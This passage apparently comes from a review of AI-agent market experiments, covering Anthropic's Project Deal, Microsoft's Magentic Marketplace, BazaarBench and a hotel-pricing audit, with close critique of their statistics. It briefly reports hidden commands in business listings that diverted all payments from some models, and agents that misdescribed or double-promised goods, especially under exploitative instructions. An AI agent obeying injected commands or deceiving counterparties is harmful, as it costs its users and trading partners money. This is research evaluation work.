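The agents' results nevertheless varied at least as much as those of the human bargainers. Individual characteristics of the people who instructed the agents explained about 17 per cent of the variation, although the agents had no access to this information. Embeddings, which are numerical representations of text, explained 63 per cent. *Agentic Interactions* (2026) calls the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" and treats it as a possible new source of inequality. According to Imas and colleagues, better models made "not much of a difference".

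### Project Deal

In all these experiments, the researchers decided what the goods were worth. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used people's own belongings, which other participants might want. In December 2025, the company recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office and gave each a budget of $100, paid afterwards as a gift card and adjusted for what they had bought and sold. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave, which one person said should be like an "exasperated cowboy down on his luck".

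The interviews became instructions for the agents, which then traded on the office's Slack channels. The software picked agents in random order, and each could post an item, make an offer or close a deal. Their owners could not step in or approve a purchase. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In Runs A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In Runs B and C, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants knew that only one run would count, but not which. They rated the results of all four before Anthropic told them that Run A counted.

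In Run A, the agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, worth just over $4,000 in total. Their owners then met to exchange the goods. One owner received the same model of snowboard he already had. Another had told her agent to buy itself a present, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls.

The effect of the model was estimated from the two runs that mixed Opus and Haiku agents. The same person completed about two more deals with an Opus agent than with a Haiku agent (p = 0.001). Anthropic also compared prices for the same item across runs, accounting for the model on each side. Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average (p = 0.030) and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less (p = 0.015), differences of 12 or 13 per cent of the average sale price of $20.05. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. Anthropic also reports that Haiku buyers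 paid Opus sellers $24.18 on average, against $18.63 when both agents were Opus, but these averages cover different goods, and the $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated effect of the buyer's model.

Anthropic randomised which model a person got, but not which deals took place. The company notes that if Opus agents were better at finding promising trades, even the estimates for matching items may overstate how well they haggled. This hardly matters to the owner, since finding the right buyer is part of the agent's job.

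Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Averages near the midpoint of 4 don't show that individual deals were fair, because deals that are unfair in opposite directions cancel out. Satisfaction, rated on a separate scale, was 0.217 points higher with Opus, but the difference was not statistically significant.

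Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage. The best evidence is how 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other ranked their results. Seventeen preferred their results with Opus and 11 those with Haiku. If everyone had picked at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about 35 per cent of the time. But a sample of 28 is also weak evidence that people had no preference. At least 20 would have had to choose Opus for the result to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and if the true preference for Opus were 17 in 28, an experiment of this size would reach that threshold only about one time in six. Participants may have noticed a difference, and many may also have cared more about which items they got than about a couple of dollars.

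### Which findings reappeared

| Finding in the arenas | Result in Project Deal |
|---|---|
| A stronger model gets better prices | Reappeared for buyers and sellers |
| The model matters more on one side of the deal | Did not reappear: the two effects were nearly equal |
| Pushy agents gain more per deal but lose more deals | Did not reappear: neither effect was significant |
| Results depend on who writes the instructions | Tested only for aggressive instructions |
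| Agents go over budget or sell below cost | No rate reported |
| Hidden commands make opponents reveal their position | Not tested |

The finding that stronger models get better deals deserves the most trust, because it held across different games, goods and developers. The size of the advantage varied, however. Buyers using weaker models paid 1 to 2 per cent more in Zhu and colleagues' experiment and about 12 per cent more in Project Deal, perhaps because second-hand goods have no retail price to keep the two sides' offers close. A company that used the simulated experiment to budget for its losses would have underestimated them by a factor of six or more.

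Only one of the four runs led to an exchange of goods, and every agent in that run was Opus, so nobody took home anything a Haiku agent had bought. The comparison between models therefore comes from simulated trades, though the owners, their belongings and their wishes were real. This is clearly better than using an invented currency, but it can't show whether the people Haiku bought for would have regretted the purchases a month later.

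The trial also put little pressure on the traders. They were colleagues who had volunteered and would meet at the exchange, and one told Claude that he wanted to be thought of as nice. No party tried to cheat, and losing a few dollars on a plush dog matters much less than overpaying for a car. Both models came from Anthropic, which sells them and benefits if customers believe that the larger one gets better deals. Anthropic did publish its estimates, p-values and several null results, which makes selective reporting less of a worry, but a test by an outside team using models from several companies would provide stronger evidence.

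Some newer tests cover conditions that the office market lacked. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) puts personal agents under institutional pressure and includes privacy and consent. *BazaarBench* (2026) simulates a second-hand market where traders can be dishonest, since sellers state the quality of their own goods and traders rate one another after the sale. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), a simulated user can send the agent private messages during a sale, and the user's presence changes how the agent behaves. Owners in Project Deal could not message their agents this way, but a household using a real agent may well want to approve the price.

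### The model or the instructions

Aggressive instructions had little visible effect in Project Deal. Items whose owners had asked for hard bargaining were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell (p = 0.43). They sold for about $6 more, but their owners had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After adjusting for this, Anthropic estimates that the instructions raised prices by about $1, which was not significant. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more (p = 0.778). Anthropic concludes that model quality mattered much more than the prompt.

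These numbers don't support so strong a conclusion. The p-value for buyers implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from a saving of roughly $3.30 to an extra cost of $4.50, which includes an effect as large as the $2.45 that Opus saved its buyers. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but participants chose their own bargaining style, and Claude later read the interviews to decide who had asked for aggression. Adjusting for the asking price was right if the sellers who asked for aggression simply owned better things. But an asking price is also an instruction, so if those sellers had decided to aim high, the adjustment removed part of what their instructions achieved.

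Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) is better evidence. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for five minutes about their reading, and let an agent trade for them. Anthropic then re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected the negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

This still seems to contradict Imas and colleagues, but the measured effect of each factor depends on how widely an experiment varies it. Their participants wrote a whole strategy for a single car, with money at stake. In Project Deal, Claude conducted every interview and a common process turned the answers into prompts, which probably reduced much of the difference between skilled and careless authors. Opus and Haiku, however, were about as far apart as one developer's range allowed. Vaccaro and colleagues can't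 resolve the question, because all their agents ran on the same model. Anthropic's results are more relevant to a platform that writes the instructions itself. A company whose staff write their own should expect larger differences between people, and can measure them by running each person's instructions on each model it is considering.

A better model or a tougher prompt helps little if the agent doesn't know what its user wants. In Project Swap, participants ranked ten books, and the agents agreed with them on 61 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. According to Anthropic, missing information about the participants limited the market more than the way the agents traded. A test that gives each agent its user's exact values can't detect this problem, and would have given a top score to an agent that bought the second snowboard at a low price.

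## Simulating a whole market

In Magentic Marketplace, which Microsoft released in October 2025, an agent can shop around, and a rival can reach the customer first. Neither is possible in most bargaining tests, because an agent deals with only one opponent.

### Inside Magentic Marketplace

Each customer and each business has an agent, and the agents act through a central server that accepts five actions. Customers' agents can search for businesses and make payments. Businesses' agents can send order proposals, which list items and prices. Both sides can send text messages and check for new ones. A business can't search for customers, so it has to wait for one to contact it.

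The customers and businesses are synthetic. In one version of the market the customers want Mexican food, and in the other they want work done by contractors. Each customer asks for one to three items and one or two other features, such as parking or live music. The software then generates businesses that all sell those items, at different prices, but only some have the required features. The larger market has 100 customers and 300 businesses, and the smaller one has 33 and 99.

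Customer i's gain from transaction j, called utility, is

Uᵢⱼ = Vᵢ × Fᵢⱼ − Pⱼ

where P is the price paid and V is what a complete order is worth to the customer. F is 1 if the order includes every item and feature, and 0 if anything is missing. Microsoft set V at twice the average price of the items. If tacos and a drink cost $15 on average, the order is worth $30, and a customer who pays $14 at a restaurant with parking gains $16. Without the parking, the same meal counts as a loss of $14.

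A real customer would still have eaten, but under this formula overlooking the parking removes $30 from the score. Finding the meal for $2 less adds only $2. The total, which Microsoft calls consumer welfare, therefore mostly measures how often agents complete an order correctly, and only secondarily how cheaply they buy.

Microsoft compared the agents with four rules for choosing among the businesses that sell the right items. The first picks a business at random. The second picks the cheapest without checking for features such as parking. The third picks at random among the businesses that have the required features, and the fourth, the optimal rule, picks the cheapest of those.

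With realistic search, an agent writes its own query and gets pages of ten results matched on menu items. Here the leading commercial models did better than picking at random or picking the cheapest, but no better than picking at random among businesses with the right features. With perfect search, the agent starts with the three best matches, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the optimum. So these two models could question businesses and complete a purchase well enough, and most of the welfare they lost with realistic search came from failing to find the right businesses.

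When Microsoft raised the number of search results from 3 to 100, welfare fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, by 44 per cent with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and by 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. Gemini sent more than 110 messages per customer, but its welfare still fell, from about 1,700 to 1,350. Microsoft suspects that the simulation's design contributed. An agent that contacts many unsuitable businesses receives many unsuitable proposals early on, and the agents tended to accept early proposals.

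In another experiment, some businesses put fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or hidden commands into their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. Microsoft reports that hidden commands diverted all payments from GPT-4o and two smaller open models to the cheating business.

### The advantage of the first proposal

The best-known result from Magentic Marketplace is that agents tend to accept the first proposal they receive. When three businesses sent proposals, GPT-4o accepted the first every time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 93.3 per cent of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 86.7 per cent. The lowest rate was 60 per cent, for GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, and it accepted the third proposal in only 13.3 per cent of those cases. Microsoft describes this as a 10-to-30-fold advantage for response speed over quality.

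Gemini's 13-fold advantage is less precise than it sounds. All of these percentages are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that each comes from about 15 purchases. If so, the advantage compares 13 purchases with one, and no model could show a finite ratio above 14. GPT-4.1's 60 per cent would be compatible with a true rate of about 32 to 84 per cent. The pattern across models is still far too strong to be chance.

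The cause is harder to identify. According to Microsoft's *Marketplace Protocol*, agents check for messages periodically, and each proposal arrives as a separate message. The customer's agent then chooses one action at a time, according to Microsoft's guide to the agents. When the first proposal arrives, it may be the only one the agent has, so the agent may be deciding whether to pay now or wait for offers that may never come, rather than comparing offers.

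Accepting the first suitable offer can be sensible. If the price of the $15 meal is normally distributed across restaurants with a standard deviation of $2, the cheapest of three suitable offers will be about $1.70 below the average. A customer whose agent takes the first suitable offer gains $15 on average, against $16.70 for one whose agent waits for all three. This small difference may explain why GPT-4.1 could accept early proposals and still come close to the optimum when the search had already removed the unsuitable businesses. If the three proposals were identical, the customer would gain nothing by waiting.

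The customer's small loss can still be a serious problem for sellers. A restaurant that improves its food or cuts its prices gets little for it if a faster competitor has already made the sale. Whether a platform can fix this depends on whether the bias comes from the models or from the way proposals arrive, and an experimenter could separate the two by changing the protocol:

| Rule for proposals | Meaning of a continued preference for the first |
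|---|---|
| One at a time, and the agent may pay at once (Microsoft's rule) | The agent may prefer early offers, or may just see no reason to wait |
| One at a time, but the agent may pay only after the third | The agent prefers the offer it read first |
| All together at a deadline, in random order | A position effect, like those in the mock store, that no longer rewards speed |

Later proposals should also be better than the first by known amounts, so the experimenter can calculate how much money the agent gives up by choosing the first.

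Nobody appears to have published a rerun of Magentic Marketplace with either of these changes, but there is indirect evidence. When Microsoft tested search results in the same market, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each of three identical businesses about equally often, regardless of its position in the list, so these models had no general preference for whatever came first.

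*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) showed 28 models pairs of hotels side by side, in both orders, in 3,600 tasks. Five of the models, all small and open, picked the first hotel 88 to 100 per cent of the time, almost regardless of price or quality. None of the other 23 picked it more than 80.7 per cent of the time. Buecheler and colleagues, whose reference model is GPT-4o, found that the first of two products won 56.3 per cent of 14,976 trials, and about 65 per cent when the added sales text had little effect. In Microsoft's market, GPT-4o accepted the first of three proposals every time.

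*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), by contrast, found that the first offer in simulated trading influenced later agents on both sides of the market. Agents on the side that moved second nearly always opened at the worst price they were prepared to accept, which gave up all their profit. So an early offer can affect language models even when they don't have to choose between paying and waiting. But the experiment measured whether the first offer influenced later agents, not whether they accepted it.

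The evidence suggests that the arrival rule causes most of the effect by letting agents stop early, which they readily do. A platform could remove the reward for speed by collecting proposals until a deadline. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) uses such a rule. Its four merchants bid simultaneously without seeing one another's offers. Each customer always takes the offer with the highest utility, so the design doesn't test how well a language model would choose among the same offers.

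### Market shares and benchmark scores

Agents in Magentic Marketplace learn nothing from one purchase to the next, and businesses don't lose customers by serving them badly. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with repeat customers. The products are seven AI systems that answer factual questions, and the customers are simulated users who can switch between them.

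Kim and colleagues first gave all seven systems the same 500 questions and scored their answers. Then they created ten simulated users, each with preferences among the systems. At every step, the software sampled five users and gave each a question. The user picked a system, usually one it preferred but occasionally another, and adjusted its preference based on whether the answer was correct. Six systems competed for 100 steps, then the seventh joined for another 100. In one simulation the late entrant was Qwen3, the best on the benchmark, and in the other it was DeepSeek V3.2, an average performer.

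The table compares shares of questions during the second 100 steps, when all seven systems were available in both simulations. The "proportional share" is what each system would get if users divided their questions in proportion to benchmark scores.

| System | Benchmark score | Proportional share (%) | Share when Qwen3 entered late (%) | Share when DeepSeek entered late (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
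| Qwen3 | 60.2 | 28.9 | 36.0 | 57.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 42.5 | 20.4 | 29.4 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.3 | 27.7 | 13.3 | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 27.6 | 13.2 | 11.6 | 12.0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.2 | 9.2 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.8 | 8.1 | 6.6 | 3.2 |
| GPT-OSS | 14.4 | 6.9 | 6.4 | 4.2 |

When Qwen3 entered late instead of at the start, its share was more than 20 percentage points lower and Kimi K2.5 got nearly twice as many questions. Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares. It is 10,000 for a monopoly and about 1,430 for seven equal firms. In these simulations, it was 2,430 when Qwen3 entered late and 3,789 when DeepSeek did.

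This is path dependence, in which early events keep affecting the outcome after their cause has gone. It happens here because a user learns only about the systems it tries. Suppose one system answers 60 per cent of questions correctly and another 40 per cent. A user who tries each once has a 16 per cent chance (0.4 × 0.4) of seeing the better one fail and the worse one succeed. That user will then consult the worse system more often, and may take a long time to try the better one again.

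Much of this path dependence is built into the updating rule. If users never adjusted their preferences, the shares would stay about where they started. If every user tested all the systems thoroughly and then always used the best, Qwen3 would take nearly the whole market in both simulations. Kim and colleagues chose a rule between these extremes, so the strength of the path dependence depends on how fast preferences change and how often users explore. The rule also leaves out prices, waiting times, advertising and advice from friends, any of which could strengthen or weaken a lead. A departure from proportional shares is also weak evidence that a market is unfair, because well-informed users would have no reason to send a quarter of their questions to a system they knew was worse.

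Some of the smaller findings have weak support. Kim and colleagues suggest that an average system entering a concentrated market will struggle to win its proportional share, but DeepSeek got 12.0 per cent as a late entrant and 11.6 per cent in the simulation where it was present from the start. They also report that the ranking by market share already differed from the benchmark's before Qwen3 entered, but only two pairs of neighbours had swapped places, one pair 0.15 points apart on the benchmark and the other 2.4. Repeating each simulation with different random draws would show how often such swaps happen by chance.

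Kim and colleagues also propose ways to validate simulations like theirs. One is to compare the simulated questions with logs from real users. Another is to simulate competition between systems whose real download counts or market shares are public, and check whether the simulated and real rankings agree. A third is to change something, such as making one system slower, and check that it loses users. Their own simulation would fail the slowdown test because its users respond only to correct answers. The comparison with real market shares would be the most informative, although a simulation without prices or brands could match a real ranking by luck.

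### Replacing twenty traders

Sellers in Microsoft's market can lie about themselves, but *BazaarBench* (October 2026) also records what each trader owns and has promised, so it can detect a false claim about a particular item. In its second-hand market, 100 agents buy and sell goods from a public sample of eBay listings over 30 simulated days. They have 31 possible actions, including haggling, sending photos, arranging a meeting and leaving a rating.

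The benchmark counts six types of safety failure:

- overstating an item's condition
- listing an item the seller doesn't have
- promising one item to several buyers
- confirming a deal too early, for example before delivery is due
- disclosing or requesting personal details, or moving the conversation or payment off the platform
- making claims about reputation that the platform's records don't support

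It also tracks how far each failure gets, from an idea in the agent's reasoning to an attempt, then to another trader seeing it, responding to it and suffering the result. In the market run on GPT-5.5, 143 double promises reached another trader and 141 reached the last stage. Unsupported claims about reputation reached other traders in all three markets, but no trader acted on one.

To test a model, the researchers copy the state of a market on day 30, switch 20 of its 100 agents to that model, and run the market for seven more days. The 20 agents keep their goods, personalities and trading histories, and the other 80 keep the original model, so every tested model starts from the same situation. Three starting markets, five tested models and three sets of instructions give 45 continuations.

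Under ordinary instructions to be truthful and list only what they owned, all five models promised the same item to more than one buyer. Adding sales targets and deadlines raised the number of such attempts from 71 to 107. Most of this increase came from agents trading more, as they agreed to 32 per cent more deals while attempts per deal rose by about 14 per cent.

Other instructions told the agents to exploit other traders. The table gives the share of deals agreed by the tested sellers that went through even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than stated.

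| Tested model | Ordinary instructions (%) | Instructions to exploit others (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.1 | 16.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9 | 55.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2 | 16.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.5 | 31.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.7 | 41.4 |

Someone who tested only with ordinary instructions would consider GPT-5.4 about as safe as GPT-5.5. A platform would struggle to notice the change from its own records, because the share of agreed deals that both sides confirmed fell only from 86 to 83 per cent.

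These failures depend on the platform's rules as well as the models. BazaarBench doesn't reserve an item when a seller accepts an offer, because people on real second-hand sites often arrange sales by message. A platform that reserved items automatically would prevent most double promises, whichever model its users chose. The profits from cheating also depend on an assumption about buyers. When agents were instructed to exploit others, average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent, mostly through sales of things the sellers never had. When the researchers assumed instead that any buyer who inspected a bad item would refuse it, earnings rose only from $17.65 to $18.18.

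Each of the 45 combinations ran only once. The confidence intervals come from resampling the tested agents, but agents in the same market trade with one another and react to the same events. Their results are therefore not independent, and the intervals are probably too narrow.

### Hidden quality

BazaarBench lets buyers inspect some goods before they confirm a deal. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, removes this option to study trust. In its simulation, TruthMarketTwin, GPT-4o plays every participant. A buyer sees a product's advertised quality, its price and the seller's ratings, but learns the product's true quality only after paying.

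The platform sets the prices, so a seller can't compete by charging less. An honest sale earns the seller $4 for a high-quality product and $1 for a low-quality one. Selling a low-quality product as high-quality earns $6 and costs the buyer $4. In one version of the market, buyers' ratings are the only deterrent. In the other, a seller can also attach a warrant, a deposit the seller loses if a buyer successfully challenges the claim. The deposit is $8 for a product advertised as high-quality, so a seller caught cheating loses $2 on the sale. A challenge costs the buyer $1.

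If buyers challenge a false claim with probability c, the seller's expected profit from a warranted fake is 6 − 8c, so an honest high-quality sale is more profitable when c exceeds one quarter. Buyers have good reason to challenge false claims, since a successful challenge turns their $4 loss into a $3 gain.

In the simulation, warrants cut fake sales from 45.8 to 14.0, averaged over five runs, and raised total sales from 357 to 462. Buyers' total gain nearly doubled, from 776 to 1,485, and sellers' profit rose from 1,234 to 1,625. Even without warrants, only about 13 per cent of sales were fakes, although a fake paid 50 per cent more than the best honest sale. Either the ratings restrained the sellers or the sellers weren't trying to maximise profit, and these totals don't show which.

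Lei and colleagues treat their simulation as validated because an earlier experiment with human buyers and language-model sellers also found that sellers cheated when only ratings restrained them and that warrants reduced the cheating. This match is weak support, because they chose payoffs that make cheating the best option without a warrant and a bad option with one if buyers challenge often enough. Any seller that responded to money would have produced the same pattern, and so would many simulations with completely unrealistic buyers.

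Their tests of financial pressure have a clearer flaw. Lei and colleagues told sellers about higher fees, a price war or heavy debts, and in the market without warrants fake sales averaged between 7.4 and 9.8, far below the 45.8 in the original runs. Pressure is unlikely to have made the sellers more honest. These runs also let sellers message one another, unlike the original runs, so the two sets aren't comparable. The pressure runs with and without warrants can still be fairly compared with each other. In the price war, fake sales were about as common with warrants (8.0) as without (9.8).

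### What a market adds and what it assumes

Other problems besides the race to reply first also appear only when there are many traders. An agent tested alone has no market share to lose, and it can't promise the same tablet to two buyers if only one buyer exists. The surrounding traders can also change how the same agents fare. BazaarBench measured the share of tested buyers' completed purchases that involved a seller's misdescribed, missing or doubly promised item. When deadlines were added, that share rose by about 10 percentage points in two of the starting markets but didn't rise in the one populated by GPT-5.5, so a developer who tested in only one of these markets could have concluded either that deadlines make such purchases more common or that they don't.

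A simulated market provides more information than a mock store but requires more assumptions. A mock store needs little more than a page of products and an instruction. A market also needs rules about who acts when, how long messages take, what traders remember, and what happens after a broken promise. Small choices about timing can matter a great deal, even in simulations without language models. *Testing replication for an agent-based model of market fragmentation and latency arbitrage* (2026) describes an attempt to rebuild a published simulation of financial trading from its description. The best version did not reproduce the original numbers at any setting with an information delay, although most of the qualitative relationships held.

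An experimenter can find out which assumptions matter by changing them one at a time. *Diagon* (2026), a simulated market in which agents pay one another to do tasks, does this. In one condition, agents learn which family of models they are trading with. In another, the market removes agents more quickly. *Diagon* also has agents do all their own tasks, to check whether trading improves the results. Magentic Marketplace is open source, so someone could test the arrival rule for proposals in the same way.

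Such comparisons require repeated runs, because each run is only one observation of a market, however many customers it has. A hundred customers competing for the same restaurants make a hundred purchases, but those purchases aren't independent. For roughly the cost of running Microsoft's larger market once, an experimenter could run the smaller one three times and get a first idea of how much the outcome varies.

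## Checking that the simulation contains the behaviour it names

The simulation by Lei and colleagues does not show whether buyers' ratings kept most sellers honest or whether the sellers were not trying to make money. In the second case, its results are hardly evidence about ratings.

Many benchmarks leave questions like this open. In *Measuring what Matters*, the review of 445 benchmarks mentioned earlier, 29 expert reviewers found that about 78 per cent of the benchmarks defined what they were meant to measure. The reviewers considered 48 per cent of those definitions contested, so about four in ten benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Just over half came with evidence that they measured the right thing, and 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. The exact figures depend on judgement, since two reviewers who read the same paper agreed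 only moderately. A simulated market is harder to define than a set of arithmetic problems, because its designer must specify how the other participants behave as well as what the tested agent should do.

Zhu and Chang audited their own simulated hotel market after it produced a result they could not defend. They had built it to test whether two platform rules make guests and hotels better off. The information rule blocks questions about a guest's budget, urgency and alternatives but allows questions about needs. The conduct rule limits the compulsory part of an offer to the essentials, so the guest can decline everything else. In the first version, the two rules together raised average welfare by 87.4, 35.0 and 28.8 units per guest for models with 1.5, 3 and 14 billion parameters, respectively.

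### Surplus, profit and welfare

For an offer S at price p, the audit uses these definitions:

Buyer's surplus = V(S) − p − o

Seller's profit = p − C(S)

Welfare = buyer's surplus + seller's profit = V(S) − C(S) − o

V(S) is the value of the offer's contents to the guest, and C(S) is their cost to the hotel. The guest's outside option, o, is what the guest would gain from the best alternative. If there is no deal, all three are zero.

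Suppose a guest values a room at 200, the room costs the hotel 120, and the guest would gain 20 by booking at another hotel.

| Price | Buyer's surplus | Seller's profit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| 180 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 190 | 0 (no deal) | 0 | 0 |

Raising the price from 150 to 180 moves 30 units from the guest to the hotel and leaves welfare at 60. At 190, the guest does better elsewhere. As in the earlier hotel example, the price cancels out when welfare is calculated, so a platform rule can change welfare only by changing which deals happen or what they contain.

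### Four checks and two verdicts

Zhu and Chang propose four checks that a study should pass before anyone draws conclusions about a rule. A verdict of "invalid" means a known flaw in the design rules out the claimed interpretation. "Inconclusive" means the question makes sense but the evidence is too weak to answer it. Neither verdict means the rule has no effect.

| Check | Invalid if | Inconclusive if |
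|---|---|---|
| The seller responds to its incentive | Evidence shows that it does not | The test of its response is too small or gives mixed results |
| Only the rule differs between conditions | Something else differs too | – |
| The effect exceeds run-to-run noise | – | There are too few guests or runs to tell |
| The study counts all gains and losses | – | – |

To pass the last check, a study must report completed deals, buyer's surplus, seller's profit and welfare together. Zhu and Chang don't specify a verdict for a study that fails this check, but they allow conclusions about a rule only after a study passes all four.

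### The seller's response to its incentive

If a seller is trying to make a profit, a stronger instruction to do so should not make it earn less. Zhu and Chang gave their 14-billion-parameter model three versions of the seller's instructions and had it bargain twice with each of three guests under each version.

| Instruction | Average profit | Seller's share of the gain | Questions per conversation probing what the guest would pay |
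|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with the platform | 25.8 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Act in your own interest (standard) | 57.5 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| Push hard for profit | 33.8 | 0.37 | 0.83 |

The strongest instruction made the seller ask five times as many probing questions, but the seller's profit was 41 per cent lower than with the standard instruction. The result is inconclusive because there were only six conversations per instruction, so two or three lost deals could account for the whole drop.

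But lower profit is not always a bad sign. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated a market for expert services, such as car repairs, in which only the seller knows how much work the customer needs. Four GPT-5.1 sellers competed for four customers over 16 rounds. In all four versions of the market, sellers told to maximise their own payoff earned less than sellers with no stated objective. In the version with no safeguards or reputations, they earned 1.31 per round, compared with 2.04 for sellers with no stated objective.

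Those sellers had rivals, and all of them had received the same instruction. A seller that cuts its price to win customers is seeking profit, even if all the sellers earn less when they all do it. Standard theory predicts a profit of 1 for self-interested sellers in the version without safeguards, so the instruction moved the result closer to the prediction. Zhu and Chang's hotel seller had no rival, so its lower profit is harder to explain this way. In a competitive market, an experimenter could give the stronger instruction to only one of four sellers and check whether it earns more than the others.

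### Keeping everything else the same

The first version of the hotel study changed both the rules and how the room was sold. Without the rules, the seller offered one package at one price, and the guest had to accept or reject all of it. With the rules, the seller offered a basic package plus optional extras, and software chose the combination that was best for the guest. A guest who disliked only the sea view could drop it when the rules were in place, but otherwise had to turn down the whole room to avoid it.

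Zhu and Chang then gave every seller the same offer format and every guest the same software for choosing. A seller without the rules could still force extras on a guest by putting them in the basic package, so the harm the conduct rule was meant to prevent remained possible.

| Model size (parameters) | Welfare effect, first version | Welfare effect, same format and choice rule | 95 per cent interval for the corrected effect |
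|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | +87.4 | +7.2 | −8.1 to 23.8 |
| 3 billion | +35.0 | −13.9 | −26.2 to −5.2 |
| 14 billion | +28.8 | +23.8 | −1.5 to 56.6 |

The correction removed 92 per cent of the smallest model's gain and reversed the sign of the middle model's result. The original result is not valid evidence about the two rules. The corrected version passes this check, but its results differ in sign across three sizes of the same model, so they don't show that the rules do harm either.

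A platform that would introduce the new offer format and the rules together could reasonably want to measure their combined effect. Zhu and Chang accept such a comparison if the study describes the format as part of the change. But the platform would still want to know which part helps, because it could adopt the new format without restricting what sellers ask.

### Separating the effect from noise

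The largest model's gain of 23.8 survived the correction, but there were reasons to doubt it. The two rules raised welfare only when combined, and separately they lowered it by 3.5 and 8.4 units. Most of the gain came from four more guests booking, 27 out of 30 instead of 23, and each guest had bargained only once under each condition.

Zhu and Chang picked the four guests with the largest gains and ran each three more times with and without the rules. The original gains were 251, 191, 270 and 204, an average of 229. In the repeat runs, the four guests' average gains were 83.7, −68.3, 0 and 135, with a mean of 37.6 (95 per cent interval −34.2 to 109.3). Some fall was to be expected, because choosing the largest of 30 noisy results also selects the luckiest runs.

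Together, these four guests gained 916 units, but the total for all 30 guests was only about 714 (30 × 23.8), so the other 26 lost nearly 8 units each on average. Replacing the four original results with the repeated averages would bring the overall effect to about −2. That estimate would be biased against the rules, though, because Zhu and Chang did not rerun the guests with the largest losses, some of whom were probably unlucky. A fair estimate requires repeated runs for every guest.

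Treating three runs of four guests as twelve separate buyers gives an interval that is too narrow, because repeated runs do not add guests. Zhu and Chang first averaged the runs for each guest and then compared the guests. If the rules made no difference, each guest's effect would be equally likely to be positive or negative. There are 16 ways to assign signs to four effects, and half of them give an average at least as far from zero as the observed 37.6, so the p-value is 0.50. This is also weak evidence that the rules make no difference, because with four guests this test cannot give a p-value below 0.125.

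This check is again inconclusive, because with so few guests and so much variation, the repeated experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 181 units or more. If other guests vary as much, detecting an effect of 37.6 units would take 45 to 50 guests.

### Counting both sides with scripted sellers

The hotel study does pass the check on gains and losses. To test what its welfare measure would detect, Zhu and Chang replaced the language-model seller with scripts that follow fixed rules, so they knew exactly what behaviour the market contained. One script tries every possible offer and makes the most profitable one. The other forces each guest to take up to two extras that cost the hotel more than they are worth to the guest.

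The averages below, for 60 guests, follow from the published results:

| Seller and rules | Buyer's surplus | Seller's profit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-maximising seller, no rules | 0 | 169.1 | 169.1 |
| Seller that forces wasteful extras, no rules | 0 | 125.9 | 125.9 |
| Either seller, both rules | 44.0 | 100.6 | 144.6 |

The profit-maximising seller takes the guest's entire gain but wastes nothing. It includes every extra worth more than it costs, because it can charge for the full value. Economists call this perfect price discrimination. The two rules give guests 44 units but cost the seller 68.5, so welfare falls by 24.5. When the seller forces wasteful extras on guests, the same rules again give guests 44 but raise welfare by 18.7. Someone who looked only at the buyer's surplus would think the rules worked equally well in both markets.

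A platform that cares more about guests than about hotels may still prefer the rules in the first market, but it should not present the transfer from hotels to guests as new wealth. To claim a gain in welfare, it first needs evidence that real sellers force wasteful extras on guests or lose deals that the rules would save.

An experimenter can also use a script to test a seller's incentive more strictly than by comparing prompts, by measuring how far the model's profit falls short of the best possible. The standard language-model seller earned 57.5 from its three guests, about a third of the script's average. But the script had different guests, and it calculates its offer from private values that a real seller would have to discover. A script limited to information the language model could get by asking would be a fairer benchmark.

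### How far the hotel audit reaches

All of these results come from compressed versions of small, older models in one family, Qwen2.5. The same model played both guest and seller, which may have made the bargaining gentler. Newer models, or two models from different developers, might easily pass the incentive check.

The simulated guests are also unusual because 43 of the 60 have a negative outside option, meaning they would lose by going elsewhere. If the guest in the worked example had an outside option of −20 instead of 20, the welfare from the same room would be 100, and the formula would count a price of 210 for a room worth 200 as a good deal, unless it exceeded the guest's spending limit. The seller had only two rounds of questions to discover a guest's secrets, so a rule protecting those secrets had little opportunity to help. The audit is convincing evidence that the original gain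 was unreliable, but poor evidence about whether such rules would work on a real platform.

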